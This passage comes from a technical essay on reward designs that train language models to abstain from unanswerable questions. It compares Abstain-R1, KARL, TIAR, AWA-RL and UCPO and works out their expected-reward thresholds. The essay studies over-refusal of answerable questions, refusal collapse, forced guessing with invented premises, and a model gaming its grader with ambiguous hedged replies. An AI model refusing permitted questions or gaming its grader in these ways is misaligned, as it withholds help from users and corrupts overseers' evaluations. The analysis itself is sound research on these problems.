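The finished Abstain-R1 model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of them. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% and correctly explained 46.5%. On questions labelled answerable, Abstain-R1's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its false refusals rose slightly from 18.8% to 20.4%. DeepSeek-R1 answered 78.6% of these correctly and falsely refused 8.5%, so Abstain-R1 is competitive only in recognizing unanswerable questions.

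### What this reward favors

Suppose a model gives a probability u that a question is unanswerable. If the question is answerable, the model has a probability p of answering it correctly. Let c be the payment for refusing an unanswerable question, which lies between 0.3 and 1 depending on the explanation. The average rewards are:

refusing: uc − (1 − u)

answering: (1 − u)p

The point for correct formatting adds the same amount to both, so it drops out. Refusing earns more when

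u > (1 + p) / (1 + p + c)

The right-hand side is smallest, at one half, when the model has no chance of answering correctly (p = 0) and is certain to explain its refusal well (c = 1). Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than answering only if the model assigns a probability above one half to the question being unanswerable. A low chance of answering correctly lowers this threshold slightly but can't justify a refusal by itself.

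Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, certainly has an answer, so u is 0. A model that knows only that the date falls in autumn has about a 1.1% chance of guessing it. Refusing earns −1 and guessing earns 0.011 on average, so the model scores higher by guessing, even though it would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Under the ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1, the same guess would earn about −0.98 on average and abstaining would earn 0, so the model should abstain.

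A mathematics problem that may lack a condition is less clear-cut. Suppose the model puts the chance that something is missing at 60%, and would solve a complete problem 80% of the time. With c = 1, refusing earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 and answering earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so answering earns more even though the answer has only a 32% chance of being right. If the model is 70% sure that something is missing, refusing earns more, at 0.40 against 0.24. But if it can't say what is missing, c is 0.3 and refusing earns −0.09, which is again less than answering. In that case, the model must be about 86% sure that something is missing before refusing earns more than answering.

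In practice, c was probably well below 1. Liang and colleagues compared their grader with o4-mini, a stronger model, on 174 explanations for problems from the same collection as the training set. The grader accepted 61 and o4-mini accepted 153. If the grader was equally strict during training, the average reward for a correct refusal was about 0.55, and refusing was worthwhile only when u exceeded 65%, even for a model with no chance of answering.

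The charge removes the incentive behind refusal collapse. With 30% of the problems unanswerable, refusing everything earns at most 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per question, while answering everything earns at least 0. Without the charge, refusing everything would earn up to 0.3 and answering everything would earn 0.7p, where p is the fraction of answerable problems the model solves. If p were below 43%, the model could earn more by never answering.

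### What the charge changed

Liang and colleagues trained versions with charges of 0, 0.5 and 1, and others with part of the training left out. Selective accuracy below covers only the answerable questions.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Selective accuracy | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 60% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
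| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 67% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Charge 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 72% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Charge 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 74% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Charge 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 72% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Charge 1, no unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 68% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Charge 1, no supervised start | 53.3% | 12.5% | 61% | 65.1% | 8.5% |

These figures support the main argument for a refusal penalty, which is that the model refuses too much without one. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced false refusals by 15.8 points and increased right answers by 11.1 points. The model was therefore right on about 70% of the questions it stopped refusing, almost the same rate as on those it attempted before.

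It also made the model answer more of the questions that have no answer, so correct refusals fell by 14.3 points. Most of the change came from raising the charge from 0 to 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 slightly increased correct refusals, which the formula doesn't predict, but differences of a few points between separately trained models may be due to chance.

When trained without unanswerable data, the model almost stopped refusing. This is consistent with the formula, because u is always 0 when every question has an answer, so refusing always loses a point. This version also gave the most right answers, 10 percentage points more than the finished model. The finished model declined 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions, and it would probably have got about half of those right. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice performance on answerable questions,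 but they compare the finished model with the untrained model rather than with this version.

Without a supervised start, the model refused nearly as many unanswerable questions as the finished model, but it gave the right reason for only 13% of those refusals, compared with 81%. It had learned to get the 0.3 reward for refusing but seldom got the additional 0.7 for giving the right reason. A strict grader rarely rewards a model that starts out with poor explanations, so training has little to reinforce.

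The reward for explanations contributed less than the design suggests. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model still explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly, and 78% of its refusals gave the right reason. Most of that skill came from the supervised examples. Even a prompt with five worked examples, only one of them a refusal, raised the untrained model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, though the prompted model answered fewer answerable questions correctly than the trained model.

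Thakur and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 on their Minecraft questions, with passages from the older wiki. Abstain-R1 had not been trained with retrieved passages, so the test shows how well its training to decline transfers to them. It correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But that original model declined 75.7% when given Abstain-R1's prompt, so the prompt accounts for most of the difference. Abstain-R1 attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy score was 44.9%, down from 49.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined as many unanswerable questions and attempted more answerable ones.

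With a penalty of 1 for unnecessary refusals, Abstain-R1 still refused a fifth of the answerable questions, even though the reward makes each of those refusals worse than a guess. The model may have classified some questions as flawed when they were only hard for it, and 100 training steps may have been too few to undo what it learned from the supervised examples. Longer training with the same reward could well lead to more guessing.

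### How forced answers show

The clearest sign of forced answers is a model that almost never abstains but still gets many questions wrong. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized a model 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. When the training set contained no unsolvable problems, the model stopped refusing altogether, which they call "capability collapse". When the training set included such problems, the penalty raised the model's accuracy on solvable problems and slightly lowered the rate at which it detected unsolvable ones.

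Accuracy alone can hide forced guessing, because some guesses are right. Suppose a model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 50 right. If a charge for refusing makes it guess on the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right on each, it gets 54 right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, but selective accuracy falls from 83% to 54% and errors rise from 10 to 46. In Abstain-R1, selective accuracy was almost the same with a charge of 0 as with a charge of 1, which also suggests that the charge forced few hopeless guesses on answerable questions.

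When a model is forced to answer an unanswerable question, it usually invents a premise, like the 18 numbers on the blackboard. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe models that estimate a missing quantity, for example by assuming a typical number of students on a campus, and then calculate with it. The arithmetic can be correct, so a reader who doesn't compare the solution with the question may not notice the invented premise.

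When a model denies a true premise, the error can be mistaken for caution. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in Minecraft, and Qwen3-32B replied that the item did not exist and so would give 0 points. The armor does exist and gives 4 points, but it was newer than the documents the model had. A grader that counts every challenge to a question as an abstention would credit this reply.

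Models often express uncertainty in their reasoning but leave it out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found many expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. Gu and colleagues measured this difference after training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with GRPO on a mix that included questions with missing information. The trained model detected that information was missing in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%, up from 21.1% before training.

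Their remedy requires the model to first write a verdict on whether the question is answerable, then stop and decline if the verdict is no. The reward includes a point for acting in line with the verdict, and the model then declined almost every question in which it had noticed a gap.

This helps with unanswerable questions but not with answerable ones that the model can't solve. Gu and colleagues also deduct a point for declining an answerable question but nothing for a wrong answer. A model that judges a question answerable and then admits that it can't solve it loses the point for consistency instead. Either way, declining scores one point less than answering wrongly. That is an odd choice for a method motivated mainly by medicine, where Gu and colleagues say an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal.

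### When a charge is worth its price

Whether a charge helps depends on how many unanswerable questions users ask and how heavily errors are penalized. The table uses results from Liang and colleagues to roughly estimate how their model with a charge of 1 compares to the one with no charge, for different shares of unanswerable questions. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The last column gives the error penalty λ above which the model with no charge would score higher.

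| Unanswerable share | Extra right answers per 100 questions | Extra wrong answers per 100 questions | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 9.5 | 0.6 |

The charge is clearly worthwhile when nearly all questions have answers and an error does no more harm than a right answer does good. It would suit a homework helper whose pupils check their results. At λ = 5, the charge loses points in all three rows.

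The labels also have to be reliable. Shi and colleagues used o3-mini to turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones, then checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of the rewrites correct. On the rest, a model earns 0 for finding the right answer and a reward for refusing. The opposite mistake is worse when unnecessary refusals are penalized, because a model loses a point for correctly refusing a question that is labelled answerable but lacks a necessary condition.

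Puzzles avoid much of this trouble because a program can prove when one has no solution. Peng and colleagues used exhaustive search for the game of making 24 from a few numbers, and similar checks for mazes and graphs. Their trained Qwen3-4B detected 99% of the impossible number games but only 40% of competition mathematics problems with a hidden contradiction. Label quality is one possible reason for the difference, but the mathematics problems were also harder, and the training set contained only 32 unsolvable ones.

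A question about an obscure fact can be correctly labeled "answerable" because somebody knows the answer, even if the model doesn't. Penalizing refusals is therefore safest when the model could answer nearly every answerable question, such as when the answer is in a passage it has just read.

A charge is also not always needed to prevent over-refusal. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with a binary accuracy reward on a set in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention improved, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 2 points. The formula may explain why this went better than training Abstain-R1 without a charge. When a false refusal carries no extra penalty, refusing earns more expected reward than answering once u exceeds p / (p + c). With c = 1, that threshold is 23% for a model that solves 30% of answerable questions and 47% for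 one that solves 90%. A capable model already loses a lot of reward by refusing, so it needs a smaller charge.

If a charge is necessary, the designer can keep it from forcing answers by making errors cost more. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining an answerable question loses d. For a question that certainly has an answer, abstaining pays when

p < (λ − d) / (1 + λ)

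Abstaining is still worthwhile when the model is unsure enough, as long as the charge d is smaller than the error penalty λ. With a charge of 1 and an error penalty of 2, for example, the model should abstain when its confidence is below 33%. Shi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Gu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues all gave wrong answers a reward of 0, so their experiments don't test a charge combined with an error penalty.

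The error penalty would also bring back some of the risk of refusal collapse. With 30% unanswerable questions, a charge of 1 for each unnecessary refusal and a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, refusing everything would earn up to −0.4 per question. Answering everything would earn more only if the model answered over 76% of the answerable questions correctly.

Peng and colleagues avoid the conflict in another way, by letting the model either call a problem unsolvable or say that it is beyond the model's ability. The penalty of 0.5 applies only to a false claim that a problem is unsolvable, so a model that is stuck doesn't have to guess. The reward for admitting inability depends on how often the model's sampled attempts succeed. With this reward design, Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%.

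## Set the reward for silence question by question

Peng and colleagues based their reward for admitting inability on how often the model's sampled attempts succeeded. A designer can set the reward for any abstention the same way, without labels showing which questions have answers. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, and the share that are correct is a rough measure of how hard the question is for the model. Several methods from 2026 use such a measure to reward abstention more on questions the model tends to get wrong.

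Every question can have the same confidence threshold even when the reward for silence varies by question. If the reward for silence falls as the chance of success p rises, while the average reward for answering rises, the two are equal at only one value of p, which is the threshold for every question. Varying the reward then mainly changes how strongly training pushes the model to answer above the threshold and to stay silent below it.

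### Penalizing silence when another sample is right

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to discourage abstention only on questions the model can sometimes answer. The method samples eight responses to a question and checks whether any are right.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | −1 | 1 |

In the Le Bas example, two responses say "Paris", so each "I don't know" earns −1. If every response that named a city had said "Lyon", each "I don't know" would have earned 1.

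The rule doesn't mention a confidence threshold, but it implies one. Suppose the other seven responses in the group all attempt an answer, and each has a chance p of being right. Silence then earns 1 with probability (1 − p)⁷, when all seven are wrong, and −1 otherwise. An attempt earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Silence therefore pays more when

(1 − p)⁷ > p

At p = 20% the left side is 21%, and at p = 21% it is 19%, so the threshold is about 20%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises the threshold to about 22%. The ternary reward's threshold is 50%. A threshold of 20% corresponds to an error penalty λ of 0.25, which suits tasks where the harm from a wrong answer is a quarter of the benefit from a right one.

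The threshold also depends on how many of the other responses attempt an answer:

| Other responses that attempt | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 15 | 13% |
| 7 | 20% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

As a model abstains more often, each abstention is less likely to share a group with a right answer, so abstaining becomes more rewarding. This could lead the model to refuse more and more, as fixed rewards do.

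To prevent the slide, Gao and colleagues split training into two stages of equal length. In the first stage, half the questions use a binary reward, so groups that contain only errors and abstentions provide no training signal. The other half use the KARL rule, which keeps the model abstaining on some questions. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL rule, and the model learns to abstain on questions it still gets wrong.

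### What KARL changed

Gao and colleagues trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The table compares KARL with the other methods they tried, using questions from the same dataset.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Supervised, reference answers | 40.0% / 0% / 60.0% | 30.1% / 0% / 69.9% |
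| R-Tuning | 24.8% / 56.8% / 18.4% | 9.3% / 87.4% / 3.3% |
| RLKF | 28.7% / 30.7% / 40.6% | 24.9% / 43.2% / 31.9% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

KARL was the only method that taught the models to abstain more while clearly increasing their correct answers. It made both models answer more questions than the ternary reward did. Llama got about 60% of these extra answers right, and Qwen about 43%. Both sets of answers were worth giving under KARL's threshold of 20%, but only Llama's were under the ternary reward's threshold of 50%.

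The models did similarly well on other subjects. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, KARL cut Llama's errors from 43.9% to 9.5% and raised its right answers slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. The ternary reward cut errors further, to 4.0%, but Llama got only 39.0% right. On the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, KARL lowered Llama's share of right answers by about 2 points, and the ternary reward lowered it by 11.

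In Gao and colleagues' results, KARL had the highest reliability score, a measure combining right answers, errors and abstentions, on every dataset with both models except ARC-Challenge with Qwen. There the ternary reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4, although they report that KARL scored highest in every case.

The per-question rule probably accounts for only a small part of KARL's success. The next table shows how Llama's results on Natural Questions changed with the length of the first stage.

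| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward throughout | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL rule throughout, no first stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| First stage for 25% of training | 40.6% | 40.9% | 18.5% |
| First stage for 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| First stage for 75% | 43.9% | 32.1% | 24.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

Without the first stage, the KARL rule did little better than the ternary reward, although its threshold looks much lower. Most of the extra correct answers came from the first stage. A fixed ternary reward might benefit just as much from such a stage.

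The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage so that the second stage has abstentions to reinforce. CaRL, a method from another 2026 paper also titled *Knowing When to Quit*, addresses a shortage of refusals by turning failed attempts into refusals that the model can learn from.

The grader can also undermine the rule. When Gao and colleagues had a language model grade responses as right, wrong or abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous responses. A response that gave an answer but expressed doubt could pass as right if the answer was correct and as an abstention if it was wrong. The researchers therefore searched for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the rest to the grader.

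### Similar rules for search and mathematics

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had already used a similar rule for search agents. In a pilot experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, silence earned 0.5 if no response in the group was right and nothing extra otherwise. If a wrong answer earns 0 and the group has eight responses, silence has the higher expected reward when 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷ exceeds p, where p is the chance that an answer is right. This is the case when p is below about 15%.

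The agent still learned to abstain on hard questions instead of searching, and its accuracy improved less than under an ordinary reward. The low threshold did little to prevent this because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. When no response in the group is right, a reward of 0.5 for silence therefore encourages abstaining as strongly as a reward of 1 would.

In their full method, Liu and colleagues turn off the reward for silence while the agent is still improving, unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. Once the agent's validation score has stopped rising for about five steps, they turn the reward on, except for groups of eight responses that contain four or more different answers. They take this variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring. Withholding the reward there seems odd, because a model that gives many different answers is often guessing, as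 when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Even so, the method gave a 7-billion-parameter agent a better reliability score than the other search agents in the study, without lowering its average accuracy.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies KARL's rule to groups of 16 and adds a second reward. The model reasons, writes a short reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, and then answers or abstains. It earns the second reward when its reflection is correct.

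REIN also gives a large separate reward for right answers. With its published weights, a right answer earns 12 points in total and silence earns 4 or −4. Silence has a higher expected reward than answering only when p is below about 4%, assuming that the other 15 responses all attempt an answer and wrong answers earn 0, and ignoring the rewards for format and reflection.

As expected with such a low threshold, the model rarely abstained. With Qwen2.5-7B trained and tested on GSM8K, adding the abstention reward reduced coverage from 99.8% to 93.5%. Wrong answers fell from 15.2% to 9.2%, while right answers fell by 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each test question. On GSM8K, 83% of the trained model's abstentions were on questions where none of the 64 samples was correct, and the model abstained on 71% of these questions.

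These results are much better than KARL's results without a first stage. One likely reason is that the model already solved most GSM8K problems, so few groups lacked a right answer. REIN also starts with supervised training.

### A reward that follows the success rate

KARL treats a question that the model answers correctly once in eight attempts the same as one it always gets right. TIAR instead uses the share of attempts that are right, p̂. Pan and colleagues start from the ternary reward and argue that abstaining should earn 1 − 2p̂ instead of 0. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ but gives up an expected gain of p̂, and the difference is 1 − 2p̂.

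But this difference is already how much better abstaining is than answering when silence earns 0. Adding it to the reward counts it twice:

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Gain from abstaining, silence earns 0 | Gain from abstaining, silence earns 1 − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 30% | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
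| 90% | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Silence has a higher expected reward than answering when 1 − 2p exceeds 2p − 1, which again happens when p is below 50%. The new reward therefore keeps the fixed threshold that Pan and colleagues criticize in the ternary reward, and only doubles the difference in expected reward between answering and silence.

Putting the new value directly into the reward also weakens the signal for right answers to hard questions. Suppose a group of eight responses has one "Paris", four "Lyon" and three "I don't know". Only "Paris" is right, so one attempt in five is correct and the reward for silence is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The table shows the advantages under three schemes.

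| Response | Samples | Ternary reward | Silence earns 1 − 2p̂ | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | +1.98 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | +0.54 | +0.87 | +1.14 |
| "Lyon" | 4 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.90 |

Raising the reward for the three abstentions raises the group's mean and standard deviation, so the advantage of "Paris" falls by a third. When Pan and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy on AbstentionBench was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward, and its F1 score for abstention was 0.15 points higher. The F1 score combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

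TIAR avoids the problem by computing the advantages from the ternary reward first. It then adds 1 − 2p̂, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to each abstention's advantage. Right and wrong answers keep their original advantages, as the last column shows for a strength of 1. The threshold stays at 50% because the original advantage of abstaining and the added term both change sign there.

The gains were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TIAR would still win at least 17 of 31 comparisons about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but this holds only if wins from two models are combined and ties count as wins. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade both training and test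 responses, and in an earlier check that model had agreed with human graders only 82.3% of the time.

The model did much worse on some tests at a strength of 0.3. Its accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, was 37%, compared with 54% at a strength of 0, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a weak adjustment destabilizes training, but it is hard to see why 0.3 would destabilize it when 0 and 0.5 do not. Each setting had only one run, so random variation between runs seems at least as likely. If such variation can change accuracy by this much, it could easily account for TIAR's gains too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* repeated each of its reinforcement learning variants with three random seeds, and none showed a consistent gain.

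TIAR also does nothing to prevent refusal collapse. In a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, p̂ is 0, so the adjustment raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.29 to 2.29. The runs may have been too short to show the effect.

### A reward measured before training

*To Answer or to Abstain*, whose search agent refused everything when silence earned a fixed 0.05, proposes an alternative called AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). Before the main training, a model that never abstains tries each training question, which gives an estimate of its chance of success, p. In the main training, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and silence earns

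1 − p^γ

In the study, γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Lower values reduce the reward for silence to offset the agent's bias towards refusing. Any p below 5% counts as 5%.

| Measured chance p | Average reward for answering | Silence, γ = 1 | Silence, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

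Answering earns 1 with probability p, so its expected reward is p whatever the value of γ. The threshold is 50% at γ = 1 and just under 25% at γ = 0.2. The study mistakenly treats the expected reward for answering as p^γ, which would lower the threshold at γ = 0.2 to about 3%.

AWA-RL also corrects the reward during training. It computes an expected refusal rate for each batch of questions by averaging 1 − p^γ. If the agent refuses more often than expected, the reward for silence moves towards −1 on every question, and if it refuses less often, the reward moves towards 1. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%. Because 65% is halfway between 30% and 100%, each reward moves halfway to −1, and a reward of 0.37 becomes about −0.32. If the agent refused only 15% of the time, the same reward would move halfway to 1 and become about 0.69. AWA-RL smooths the refusal rate over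 several steps so that random variation doesn't keep changing the reward.

The correction protects against refusal collapse, but it can force the agent to answer. When silence earns −0.32 and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing earns more than silence even if the agent has no chance of being right. This incentive should last only until the refusal rate comes down.

The table shows averages over the same three sets of questions as the runs with a fixed reward.

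| γ | Threshold | Direct: right / abstained / wrong | After supervised start: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.2% / 36.0% / 31.8% | 45.8% / 38.3% / 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38.1% / 39.5% / 22.4% | 48.4% / 30.6% / 21.0% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 44.1% / 26.9% / 29.0% | 50.9% / 22.5% / 26.6% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 45.9% / 24.6% / 29.5% | 52.9% / 19.2% / 27.9% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 48.7% / 10.4% / 40.9% | 54.5% / 12.5% / 33.0% |
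| 0 (silence earns 0) | 0% | 49.3% / 1.7% / 49.0% | 55.2% / 1.2% / 43.6% |

After a supervised start, γ = 0.2 reduced errors by almost 16 points and right answers by only about 2. A fixed reward of 0.20 produced about as many errors but only 48.8% right answers. The advantage over a fixed reward almost disappeared at higher abstention rates. At γ = 1, the results were close to those expected from a fixed reward between 0.4 and 0.6.

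The improvement was larger without a supervised start, where even tiny fixed rewards had caused total refusal. None of the AWA-RL runs collapsed. But at γ = 1 the agent abstained on 36% of questions and got about half of its attempts right, the same as the agent with no reward for silence, so it was apparently not choosing well which questions to decline.

The study emphasizes that γ controls abstention predictably. After 20 to 30 steps, the refusal rate in training settled at a different level for each value of γ. The batch correction may explain much of this, because it steers the agent towards a refusal rate that γ determines. All the runs that rewarded silence in this way used both parts of the method, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

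### Changing the data instead of the reward

*To Answer or to Abstain* also tested two methods that don't change the reward. One adds refusals to the examples the agent imitates in supervised training. The other adds unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning and counts refusing them as correct. The table shows the results on ordinary questions.

| Share added | Refusals in supervised training: right / abstained | Unanswerable questions, direct: right / abstained | Unanswerable questions, after supervised start: right / abstained |
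|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% / 0% | 47.2% / 0.5% | 54.4% / 0.2% |
| 10% | 52.5% / 10.9% | 48.3% / 6.0% | 54.5% / 0.1% |
| 20% | 51.2% / 13.1% | 42.5% / 29.3% | 55.1% / 0.4% |
| 30% | 50.5% / 10.7% | 30.5% / 52.2% | 55.7% / 1.8% |

Adding more refusals to the supervised examples hardly changed how often the agent abstained. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the agent trained without a supervised start abstained on more than half of the ordinary questions, while the agent with a supervised start abstained on fewer than 2%. The supervised agent probably produced too few refusals for training to reinforce.

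Adding refusals to the supervised examples was still a reasonable option. Making refusals 10% of the examples reduced errors by about 10 points and right answers by half a point. However, a designer can't get more abstention by increasing that share.

### Scoring answers and abstentions separately

TIAR first computes every advantage together and then adjusts those of the abstentions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, separate the two from the start. They compute the advantages of right and wrong answers as if the abstentions were not in the group. An abstention then receives the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

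W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first part encourages abstention when errors are common. The second discourages it when the model's attempts are usually right and it already abstains often. In the original Le Bas group, with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the multiplier is about 0.16. A right answer has an advantage of 1.22, so an abstention has an advantage of 0.20.

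UCPO has no single confidence threshold, because the multiplier also depends on how often the model already abstains. Each success rate has an abstention rate at which the multiplier is zero and the push stops. Ignoring sampling noise, that abstention rate is 72% for a question the model gets right in 10% of its attempts, 44% at a success rate of 50%, and 22% at 90%. Training therefore encourages some abstention even on questions the model nearly always gets right, whereas under Chow's rule the model would always answer them at any threshold below 90%.

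UCPO prevented the extremes that Zeng and colleagues saw with fixed rewards. On mathematics, when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B learned to abstain on every training problem, while the stronger Qwen3-8B almost never abstained. With UCPO, Llama abstained on 39% of the test problems, and its selective accuracy rose to 28.5%, from 19.1% before training. On multiple-choice tests, it abstained on 47% of questions and got 58.6% of its attempts right, compared with 49.3% under a binary reward. Without the changing multiplier, Llama abstained on about 80% of the questions in both kinds of test.

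### Noisy and outdated estimates

All of these methods rely on an estimate of how often the model succeeds, and that estimate is noisy when it comes from a small group of attempts. If a model gets a question right in 25% of its attempts, eight attempts will all fail about 10% of the time, and four will all fail about 32% of the time. When every attempt fails, KARL gives silence the full reward, as if the model had no chance of answering correctly.

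Gao and colleagues found that increasing the group size from four to eight cut KARL's abstention rate on Natural Questions from 57% to 41% and raised its share of correct answers from 32% to 43%. They attribute the higher abstention with groups of four to noisy estimates, which made the model underestimate its own knowledge. The threshold formula predicts a similar change, because the threshold is 32% in a group of four. It also predicts less abstention with groups of 16, but the rate stayed about the same, at 42%.

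TIAR is less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right and the group contains seven attempts and one abstention. In 29% of such groups, most of the attempts will be right, and the adjustment will discourage abstention when it should encourage it. But p̂ averages 40% over many groups, so these errors cancel out. In KARL they do not, because the rule depends only on whether any attempt is right.

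An estimate made before training can also become outdated. In one run in *Honesty Is a Race*, a small model that hardly ever abstained raised its accuracy on the problems it answered from 71% to 79% within 40 training steps. Suppose AWA-RL measures a 10% chance of success on a question and, at γ = 0.2, sets the reward for silence at 0.37. If the agent's chance later rises to 35%, silence still earns more than answering, whereas a fresh estimate would lower the reward for silence to 0.19 and make answering the better choice. The batch correction doesn't solve this, because it moves the rewards for all questions in the same direction, regardless of which ones the agent has learned to answer.

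KARL and TIAR re-estimate the model's success rate on a question each time it appears, but they need the model to attempt an answer. If the model abstains in all eight responses, neither method gets a training signal, so neither can detect that the model has since learned to answer the question. AWA-RL still has its original estimate then. A designer could combine the two approaches by periodically sampling answers with the option to abstain removed, though this would take extra computation.

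### Guessing on rarely solved questions

KARL and REIN count a question as solvable if at least one response in the group is right, even if that response was a lucky guess. A model that is right a quarter of the time will get at least one of seven attempts right in 87% of groups. In each of those groups, KARL penalizes abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, so the model learns to give answers that are wrong three times out of four.

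Questions with few possible answers make this worse. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a random guess is right 25% of the time, which is above KARL's threshold when the other responses all attempt an answer. Training on such questions would therefore teach the model to guess even when it has no information about the subject.

Sampling more responses gives a better test of whether the model can ever produce the right answer, but it also lowers the threshold, to 13% with groups of 16 and about 5% with groups of 64. A designer who wants a higher threshold could require several right answers before penalizing silence.

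The other methods are also hard to adapt to tasks where errors have serious consequences. TIAR's threshold is always 50%. AWA-RL's can't exceed 50% while γ is at most 1, and a threshold of 80% would require a γ of about 7. That would make the reward for silence almost as large as the reward for a right answer on most questions, and would raise the batch correction's expected refusal rate to nearly 100%.

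### Poorly covered languages and topics

*To Answer or to Abstain* warns that its method, AWA-RL, could make information harder to get for some groups of people. Language models tend to do worse on minority cultures, underrepresented groups and languages with little written material. AWA-RL would measure a lower chance of success on questions about these subjects and give a larger reward for silence. The trained model would then reply "not enough information" more often to people who ask about them.

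The study did not measure this effect. Any reward with a threshold above zero should lead to more abstention on subjects where a model is less likely to be right, and abstaining is usually better than inventing an answer. But a reward that changes with the question pushes the model harder to abstain on those subjects, so it gets less practice at answering questions about them.

The grader may add to the disparity. If it rejects correct answers because they use unfamiliar names or reflect a less common point of view, the measured chance of success will be too low. Training would then reward the model for staying silent on questions it can answer.

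## Train a confidence report and decide afterwards whether to answer

All the rewards described so far let the model choose during training whether to answer. In another approach, the model answers every question and states its probability of being right, and training scores both the answer and the stated probability. Once the model is in use, ordinary software compares the stated probability with a confidence threshold and shows either the answer or "I don't know".

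Suppose the model says that Le Bas died in Paris and reports 40% confidence. A quiz app with a 25% threshold would show the answer, while an encyclopedia using the same model with a 90% threshold would not.

### Scoring a stated probability

This approach needs a score under which the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A report of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

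If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

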